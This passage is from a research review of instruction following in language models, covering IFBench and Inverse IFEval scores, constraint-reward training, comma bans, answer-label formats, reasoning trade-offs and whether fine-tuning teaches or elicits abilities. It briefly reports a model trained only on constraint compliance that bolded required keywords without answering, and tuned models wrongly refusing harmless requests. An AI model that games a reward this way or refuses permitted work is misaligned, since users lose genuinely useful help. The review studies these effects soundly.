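The score rose by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, so the training also helped with constraints it did not include. However, some of the "unseen" test constraints closely resemble training constraints. The training and test lists both include a constraint that requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Another training constraint requires a palindrome, and its IFBench counterpart requires at least ten.

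The same researchers also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. With about 32,000 prompts, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and direct preference optimisation scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, so reinforcement learning's advantage was almost entirely on familiar constraints.

The AlpacaEval 2 score fell because the program rewards only compliance, and a model can comply without being useful. One prompt in the study asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model only repeated the keywords in bold. Some constraints make a compromise between compliance and usefulness unavoidable. For example, nobody can write a good tiramisu recipe without using any word twice.

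As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model like those used in RLHF. If V is the program's score and S is the reward model's, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7;
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7;
- V if V ≤ 0.

A response that meets constraints thus gets a higher reward if it is also a good answer. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the model scored only 86.1% on IFEval and 30% on IFBench, losing most of the improvement on new constraints. Shorter training may explain some of the loss, since this model trained for 1,100 steps and the team's runs typically lasted about 2,000. But part of the original improvement probably came from prioritizing the constraint over the request.

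*VerIF* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Its training data covered broad kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), and both a program and a language model checked the responses. Scores improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that the training data lacked, though scores rose more on the types it included.

### IFBench scores in 2026

The best models now do much better on IFBench than those of 2025. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the results, and Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, published them in May.

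| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.3 to 58.6 |

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page put Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The top score had risen by only 0.4 points in about six months.

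Models with similar overall ability can score differently on IFBench. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview near the top of the same firm's general index, but scored about 20 points lower than Gemini on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following. Developers may also differ in how much they let a constraint spoil an answer, which IFBench doesn't measure.

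The rise from below 50% to above 80% is also hard to interpret because developers can now train models on IFBench's constraints too. Pyatkin and colleagues published the constraints and the code that checks them in 2025. A high score in 2026 therefore shows that a model can meet difficult constraints, but not necessarily new ones.

### Reversing the habits of training data

*Inverse IFEval* uses instructions that break conventions found in fine-tuning data, such as the habit of adding comments to code. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives English scores for OpenAI's o3-high and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length before answering ("thinking") and one that doesn't.

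| Type, with an example | o3-high | Qwen3, thinking | Qwen3, not thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed question: the right answer, 1,520, is not among the options | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Deliberate flaws: one typo in the first sentence, two in the second, three in the third | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unusual format: ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
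| Wrong answers: answer ten questions, exactly five of them correctly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Misleading resemblance: two people run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far does each run? | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Changed instruction: the prompt withdraws a request and makes another | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| False text: answer from a passage that credits H. G. Wells with a Sherlock Holmes novel | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
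| Overall | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

GPT-5-high came close to o3-high, with 73.7 overall. Scores varied most on deliberately wrong answers, from 93.9 for o3-mini to 0.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 26.2 on the Chinese versions of these questions, so the zero may not mean complete inability. The task is also harder than giving a wrong answer, because the model has to get an exact number right. If it answers six of ten questions correctly when asked for five, it fails despite a clear attempt to comply. Doubao-1.6-Thinking, a ByteDance model, failed more plainly in one published example. Told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly, it answered all five correctly.

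### How far to trust the judges

Language models mark the answers in *Inverse IFEval* because no simple program can recognise a deliberate typo or a rejected premise. The paper reports that a single model's marks agreed 88% of the time with marks that human experts had verified. Agreement rose to 98% after the researchers chose the best model to judge each type of instruction and improved the judging prompts.

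They chose the judges and prompts because these did well in such comparisons, so 98% may be a little optimistic for answers from other models. Even so, marking errors can't explain a gap as large as the one between o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, but they could easily change the order of o3-high, o3-mini and GPT-5-high, whose overall scores are within two points of each other.

### Is it "cognitive inertia"?

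The benchmark's creators attribute the failures to cognitive inertia, meaning that models keep to the conventions their fine-tuning data always follows, even when told not to. This is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary the training data or compare models before and after fine-tuning. Several of the tasks are also difficult for other reasons. Distributing six typos over three sentences requires careful counting, and the prompts with changed instructions are very long.

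The explanation also fits some of the types better than others. Comments are a strong convention in code, yet nearly all the models left them out fairly reliably when asked. The flawed questions contain no instruction to break a habit. The prompt offers four wrong options, and the model is supposed to object. When Claude 4 Opus had to work out the weight of an empty cup, it correctly calculated 75 grams, found that this wasn't an option, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value. Keeping to the options in this way could be called excessive obedience.

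Another experiment suggests that the models can do most of these tasks. When the researchers took the best of 32 attempts at each question, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. They conclude that suitable training could bring large improvements. But taking the best of 32 attempts is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 32.

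Testing the explanation properly requires a comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Two studies made such comparisons, using much simpler demands.

### Banning a comma

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. They then repeated the requests with a small restriction, such as no commas, colons, bullet points or uses of the word "the". The models usually followed the restriction, but their answers became much shorter. Llama-3.1-8B answered one question in 685 tokens, but used only 297 when told to avoid commas.

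GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and rated how thoroughly they covered the topic. The prohibition lowered its ratings by between 17% for Mistral-7B and 48% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The drop was 26% for Llama with 8 billion parameters and 35% with 70 billion, so a larger model did not necessarily do better. For GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model tested, it was 31%. Ten people with scientific or technical training rated answers from three of the models without knowing which were written under a prohibition, and their ratings dropped by about the same amount.

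A benchmark like IFEval would count these answers as successes. Ordinary quality scores can miss the problem too. When a judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, average quality fell by only 3.5%. When the same judge compared both versions side by side, it rated the restricted ones 23% less comprehensive.

The restricted answers contained about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation, because a second unrestricted answer would also leave out some claims and add others. This variation doesn't explain the human ratings, which compared whole answers.

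Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the models can write full answers without commas but fail to plan them. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas, it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to avoid commas from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%. But the rewriting instruction also told the models to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt didn't, and this may explain some of the recovered length.

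They also tried to predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state just before it began writing. A simple statistical model explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because answers under a ban are shorter and the statistical model could do well just by detecting a ban in the prompt.

Base models showed much smaller effects under the same prohibitions. The table gives the average change in comprehensiveness.

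| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7% | −48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches a few patterns for a good answer, and that a model falls back on a minimal reply when a prohibition disrupts them. Banning only conversational openings such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113, although the model could still write anything else. This drop is better evidence of a trained habit than the scores on reversed conventions.

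But base models often don't follow instructions at all, and there is no reason to expect a model that ignores a ban on commas to write less. Their unrestricted answers also scored lower, at about 6 out of 10 compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. Tuning may have made the models both better at following instructions and more dependent on habit, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

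### Answering with only a label

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* tested an even less demanding instruction, which was to answer multiple-choice questions with only the label of the correct option. Across 20 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy on the same MMLU questions was 63.1% when the options were labeled with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

The models scored lower with lettered options because they often failed to answer with a permitted label, not because they knew less. An answer counted only if it matched the label exactly, so "B. Kidney" was marked wrong when the correct label was "B". On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 98.8% of answers were permitted labels when the labels were numbers, but only 51.2% were when they were letters. Many models gave a number even when told to give a letter. Three worked examples did not help significantly.

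The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals, whereas Qwen2.5 with 32 billion largely avoided the drop, scoring 79.6% and 78.7%. All the models were open models in compressed form, and the researchers gave the largest ones only about 5% of the questions, so the results don't show that current commercial models have this problem.

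The preference for numbers seems to come at least partly from pretraining, and tuning often failed to remove it. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* compared five tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but reduced the accuracy differences between kinds of label in only five.

### Whether reasoning helps

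A model that reasons before it answers can list the constraints, draft a response and check it. This usually helped on the reversed conventions. Qwen3-235B's overall score in English was 54.2 with thinking and 40.3 without, and in Chinese it was 70.6 with thinking and 43.3 without. The thinking and non-thinking versions were released separately and may differ in other ways. But *Inverse IFEval* also tested a single Doubao model both ways, and it did better with thinking.

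Thinking lowered Qwen3's scores on three of the eight types in English, most of all on flawed questions, where the score fell from 34.8 to 5.9. Perhaps a model that works longer on a problem is more likely to pick one of the options, as Claude did with the cup.

Reasoning may also help with unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained three base models to reason before answering and rewarded them for meeting constraints. These models scored higher on IFBench than tuned models from the same families that were given similar training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base model scored 53.7% after this training and the tuned model scored 45.9%. The two groups differed in both starting model and reasoning format, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

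Training in mathematical reasoning did not have this benefit. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three checkable constraints such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. Of the 23 open reasoning models tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

Models that solved more problems mostly followed constraints better too, so the comparison between models doesn't show the trade-off between reasoning and obedience that Fu and colleagues describe. Without constraints, Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems, among the highest scores in the test, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 46.9%. When given constraints, Qwen2.5-Math-7B met all of them only 9.1% of the time. The evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments in which Fu and colleagues trained the same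 base model in different ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | All constraints met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |

Each kind of training improved performance in mathematics but reduced compliance with constraints. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, so meeting constraints earned no reward. When Fu and colleagues added a small reward for marking the reasoning as separate from the answer, compliance recovered to 14.5%, but performance in mathematics fell somewhat.

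Models also complied less often when they reasoned for longer, but this may be partly because harder problems take longer. A better test forced one small model to keep reasoning whenever it was about to stop, and the share of constraints it met fell as the reasoning grew. Fu and colleagues suspect that a constraint influences the model less once it is far back in the text. In support of this, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, though the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

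These results are compatible with the gains on *Inverse IFEval*. Reasoning lets a model work out how to meet an unusual demand, but whether it does so depends on its training. Compliance improved when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models for meeting constraints, but mostly worsened when Fu and colleagues rewarded correct answers. Both studies date from 2025 and trained small models, so the figures don't describe today's leading systems.

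Users may also want to control a model's reasoning, for instance by asking for it in a particular language or within a length limit. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, follow such instructions. Even the best model did so in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts, and compliance fell as the problems became harder.

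## Whether fine-tuning teaches instruction following or brings it out

An instruction-tuned model follows instructions far more often than its base model. It may have learned to do this from the tuning data, or the tuning may only have made it use an ability it learned in pretraining.

If fine-tuning teaches instruction following, removing the instructions from the training data should remove most of the skill, and a tuned model may manage tasks that its base model can't do however it is prompted. If fine-tuning brings out an existing skill, a little training should be enough, even if it never includes an instruction, and the tuned model should fail at tasks the base model can't do even with help. Some of the evidence concerns whether a model recognises a request and some concerns whether it can carry the request out, and the answer may differ between the two.

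### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known form of the claim that fine-tuning brings out instruction following. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves.

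Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good as text-davinci-003's or better in 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In conversations, LIMA failed in 15 of 42 replies when its tuning data included no dialogues, and in 1 of 46 after the researchers added 30 sample dialogues.

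Thirty dialogues probably didn't teach a model to converse from nothing. But a small dataset doesn't rule out teaching, because a capable model may learn from few examples. LIMA's training examples were also varied. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 test prompts and found a training example with a related format for 43. On 20 prompts without one, LIMA failed 4 times, so it didn't depend entirely on such examples. But every training example still paired an instruction with its response, and a model would learn from those pairs if fine-tuning teaches instruction following.

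### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the pairing. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. Training minimised the sum of

−log P(token | earlier tokens of the response),

so nothing in the data linked a response to the request behind it. They then gave the models ordinary instructions, and a language model compared their answers with those of the same base models tuned on complete pairs. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The response-only Llama-2 won 43.3% and the response-only OLMo 43.7%, while the untouched base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

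Some responses begin by repeating the request, which could still have exposed the model to instructions during training. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do this, and OLMo's result hardly changed when the researchers removed these openings.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, had the same idea at about the same time and called it Response Tuning. They tested it on four newer base models and three datasets. People found 90% of the answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 acceptable, and 84% of those from the 2-billion-parameter version.

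They also mixed refusals into the training responses, again without the dangerous requests that had prompted them. The models then refused dangerous requests nearly as often as models trained on pairs, though they needed more examples. They wrongly refused harmless requests with similar wording about as often as the models trained on pairs, so they probably weren't just reacting to alarming words. Even without training, a base model with a few sample responses in its prompt did about as well as one that also saw the instructions they answered.

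These results are strong evidence against the idea that models learn what a request is from the pairs. They seem to contradict the FLAN experiment, in which removing the instructions hurt performance a lot, but that model still trained on inputs and so had practice at guessing the task from them alone. Its base model also dated from 2021.

### How a model can answer without learning the pairing

A base model could link instructions to their responses and still never answer, because it assigns a higher probability to other text, such as a further request. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this link by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The base Llama-2 did so in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%.

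Training on responses then only has to make response-like text more probable across the board. In symbols, for an instruction x and a continuation y,

P_new(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · w(y) / Z(x),

where w(y) is large if y looks like a response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here are some invented numbers for the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu":

| Continuation | Before | Weight w | After |
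|---|---|---|---|
| Another request for a recipe | 0.95 | 1 | 0.16 |
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.049 | 100 | 0.82 |
| A letter to a landlord | 0.001 | 100 | 0.02 |

The weight doesn't depend on the instruction, so the recipe is 49 times as probable as the letter both before and after fine-tuning. The model answers correctly because it already ranked the recipe above the letter.

Hewitt and colleagues tested Llama-2 without fine-tuning it, adjusting its output probabilities with three handwritten rules. The first steadily raised the probability of ending the text, the second penalised repeated tokens, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. None of the rules takes the instruction into account. With them, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, ten times its win rate without them.

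That is still far from 50%, and they consider only one of the three answers they print really good. The ranking test is also easy. A tiramisu recipe shares its subject and many of its words with a request for one, so a model could rank the recipe above a letter to a landlord even if the ranking depended little on what was requested. It might rank them the same way if the instruction were to explain what is wrong with tiramisu.

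### Training on a single task

Response-only training still shows a model what a good answer looks like. To test whether that was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on one narrow task each, with inputs included, and tested them on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against its instruction-tuned counterpart.

| Training data | Llama-2 | OLMo |
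|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on mathematics explained the names instead of doing a calculation, but its answers tended to end with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions it had trained on. The exception was the model trained on chess, which replied to nearly everything with a chess game. The researchers attributed this partly to how predictable the opening moves are.

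The base models may already have been trained on instruction data, since developers now often add it to pretraining and Llama-2's data isn't public. OLMo is a better test because its developers didn't deliberately include such data, and it gave similar results. Its pretraining text could still contain many questions followed by answers, but that is compatible with the claim that fine-tuning brings out instruction following, which requires the model to have learned the skill during pretraining.

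### What the pairs add

Models trained on instruction-response pairs were consistently better than models trained on responses alone. An and colleagues tested their models on InFoBench, which splits each instruction into separate requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after training on pairs and 69% after training on responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%.

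One instruction was to write exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-only model followed the general request but put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. If tuning teaches anything about following instructions, it may well be how to follow such details precisely.

### Whether the base model sets the limit

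Responding to a request is different from being able to do the task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues asked whether tuning extends the range of tasks a model can do. They tuned 90 models. In the main comparison, they trained one copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 20,000 examples from FLAN-style data and tested it without worked examples. They gave the base version the same tests with worked examples in its prompt, since it can do little without them.

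They ranked the tasks by score for each model and found a statistically significant correlation between the rankings. Tasks that were hard for the base model tended to be hard for the tuned one. These are some of the scores:

| Task | Guessing | Base model with examples | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in the tuning data) | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (similar to the tuning data) | 50 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
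| SocialIQA, on social situations (unrelated) | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction (unrelated) | 20 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects (unrelated) | 14 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned model solved only what the base model could also solve when given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits both models in the same way, and that the tuning data also has some influence. They also cite earlier work in which tuned models struggled with base-9 addition, which follows the same procedure as ordinary addition but seldom appears on web pages.

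The correlation alone is weak support for a limit. Some tasks are easier for almost any system, and the comparison mixes accuracy with translation scores, which are lower for every model and so make the rankings more similar. The scores on unrelated tasks are better evidence, but there are only six such tasks. On SNLI and QNLI, the tuned model scored well above the base model, which did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something new, or a few examples may not have been enough to bring out what the base model could already do. The researchers did not examine the pretraining data, so the limit is an inference from the scores.

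Another of their experiments fits well with the claim that fine-tuning brings out instruction following. They trained a version of the model to write its own worked examples before answering, and then gave these examples to the base model. The base model scored 54.1 on SocialIQA with the examples and 36.9 without any. The tuned version could evidently identify an unfamiliar task well enough to write examples of it.

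### Which tokens tuning changes

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared tuned models with their base models token by token. They gave the base model an instruction and the tuned model's answer up to a certain point, then checked how the base model ranked the next token in that answer. They did this for fully tuned models and for those tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

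After LoRA tuning, most tokens were ones the base model would have chosen too. The differences were mostly in the first 5% of each sentence, so tuning may have mainly taught the model how to begin. Answers were about as good after tuning on 1,000 examples as on 326,000. Full tuning changed the token probabilities much more, but the answers got worse, partly because the models borrowed details from training examples on similar subjects. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning on the open datasets of the time added neither knowledge nor skills. They limit this conclusion to single replies in open-ended chat and warn against applying it to fine-tuning that aims at a particular ability.

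Agreement on most tokens is limited evidence that the base model can already follow instructions, because the model is given the start of a good answer and continuing a text is what it does best. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and the other 5% could be very hard to learn. Similarly, a single token may determine the whole answer to a multiple-choice question.

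### The case for teaching

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), and had not levelled off at the largest amount of data tested. If tuning taught only style, the gains should have levelled off quickly. The trend in accuracy was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

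They also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

In another test, they trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems, and the other copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA copy's responses better 84.4% of the time. Much of the evidence that fine-tuning brings out instruction following comes from similar judges, which may favor a pleasant manner over a correct answer. This is less of a problem for the response-only experiments, because both models in those experiments were trained on the same responses and presumably wrote in the same style.

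The gains from adding more kinds of task to FLAN and its successors are evidence for the same conclusion, because they continued far beyond a thousand examples. But a model can score better without gaining new abilities. If it used to solve a problem one time in five and now solves it four times in five, it has improved a great deal at something it could already do.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the two sides have partly been arguing about undefined words. They propose to measure how much information a model needs in order to reach a given score. For a task T, a score δ and a model θ,

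C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program includes any prompt, training data or added parameters. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model shortens the program needed for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers tried various methods and kept the shortest programs they found, which gives an upper limit on the minimum length.

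A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics. For instruction following, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a much longer program, about 3 megabytes, to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. A copy with random parameters never scored above 26.6%, and presumably got that far because some constraints are easy to meet by chance. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference, though that training had included data for IFEval.

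So pretraining supplies most of what is needed, and tuning makes it much easier to reach. Whether 3 megabytes is superficial is a matter of judgment. It is about half a million words of plain English, though very little next to terabytes of pretraining text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold for what counts as superficial.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning has made the question more pressing, since a model that learns from its own attempts might discover something that nobody showed it. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model many attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

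1 − (1 − p)^k.

Even a rare success is therefore likely to turn up if k is large. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) calls it expansion when the trained model solves a problem the base model can't solve in any number of attempts, and better efficiency when both can solve it but the trained model does so more often.

The definition of expansion is almost impossible to satisfy if applied strictly, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability and would eventually produce any answer. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that RLHF can't create a line of reasoning to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true but runs into the same difficulty, because the probability is never quite zero. In practice, saying that a base model "can't" produce an answer has to mean that it doesn't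 within a few dozen or a few hundred attempts.

By that standard, most of the evidence from mathematics suggests that training makes models more reliable at what they could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning their trained versions used, and that the range of problems they could solve often shrank during reinforcement learning. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could extend that range. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much longer training raised accuracy further, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper attributes partly to better reasoning.

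*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared twenty training recipes and found that training mainly helped models finish their answers within the length limit and answer correctly more consistently. For 40 problems that the base model solved only some of the time, the paper used another language model to look for the step that made the trained model's solution succeed. Whenever it found one, the base model had also written that step in other attempts.

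Agents, which work through a task in several steps and may use tools, are the main exception. *KARL* (2026) reports that training let an agent solve problems its base model had never solved, and that the trained agent's best result was better than the base model's however many attempts both were allowed. A 2025 survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that about two thirds of the mathematics and programming studies mainly stressed gains on the first attempt, while about a third reported gains over many attempts.

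*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Rewards alone make existing behaviour more frequent. When training also includes search, tools or new information, the model can reach behaviour it would practically never have produced by itself, and rewards can then make that behaviour frequent too.

Most of these studies concern reasoning, but the little evidence on instructions looks similar. *VerIF* gave two fine-tuned models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, and their scores were over 20% higher than with one attempt, so they could already meet many of the constraints they usually missed. Pyatkin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B without first training it on demonstrations. It reached 87.8% on IFEval, compared with 89.1% for the tuned version after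 the same reinforcement learning. A program can only reward responses that a model produces, so the base model must have met some constraints from early on.

### What the two claims predict for reversed instructions

Reversed instructions are a harder test than recipe requests of the claim that fine-tuning brings out an existing ability to follow instructions. Suppose the instruction is "Choose the incorrect option" and the possible answers are "A" and "B". Both letters look equally like responses, so the weight w(y) is the same for each, and training on responses alone should not change which one the model prefers. If the base model chooses "A" by default, the tuned model will still choose "A", even if it has become more helpful in other ways.

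If fine-tuning brings out an ability the base model already has, success should depend on the base model. A model that can reverse an answer when given worked examples or room to reason should need only a little tuning to do so on request, and one that can't should still fail after tuning. If fine-tuning instead teaches the ability, the model should need practice with instructions that change the right answer, and ordinary instruction data should not provide that practice.

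Earlier results partly support both claims. PaLM could handle most negated questions after one worked example with its reasoning, so a large base model had the ability without instruction tuning. But the GPT-2 models fine-tuned on film reviews needed some negated sentences in their training data. Instruction tuning also made PaLM less likely to adopt reversed labels from examples. This doesn't follow from either claim, and it suggests that tuning can suppress an ability as well as bring it out.

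The claims are compatible if they describe different parts of the process. A base model may learn during pretraining what "incorrect" means in an instruction, while tuning determines how much weight the model gives that word over a familiar answer. To check this, researchers could train copies of one base model on responses alone, on ordinary instruction-response pairs, and on pairs that include reversed instructions, then test all the copies on kinds of reversal that none had seen. If only the last copy succeeded, and the base model failed even with examples and many attempts, that would be good evidence that tuning taught the skill. If the base model succeeded with that help, tuning would more likely have brought out an ability the model already had.
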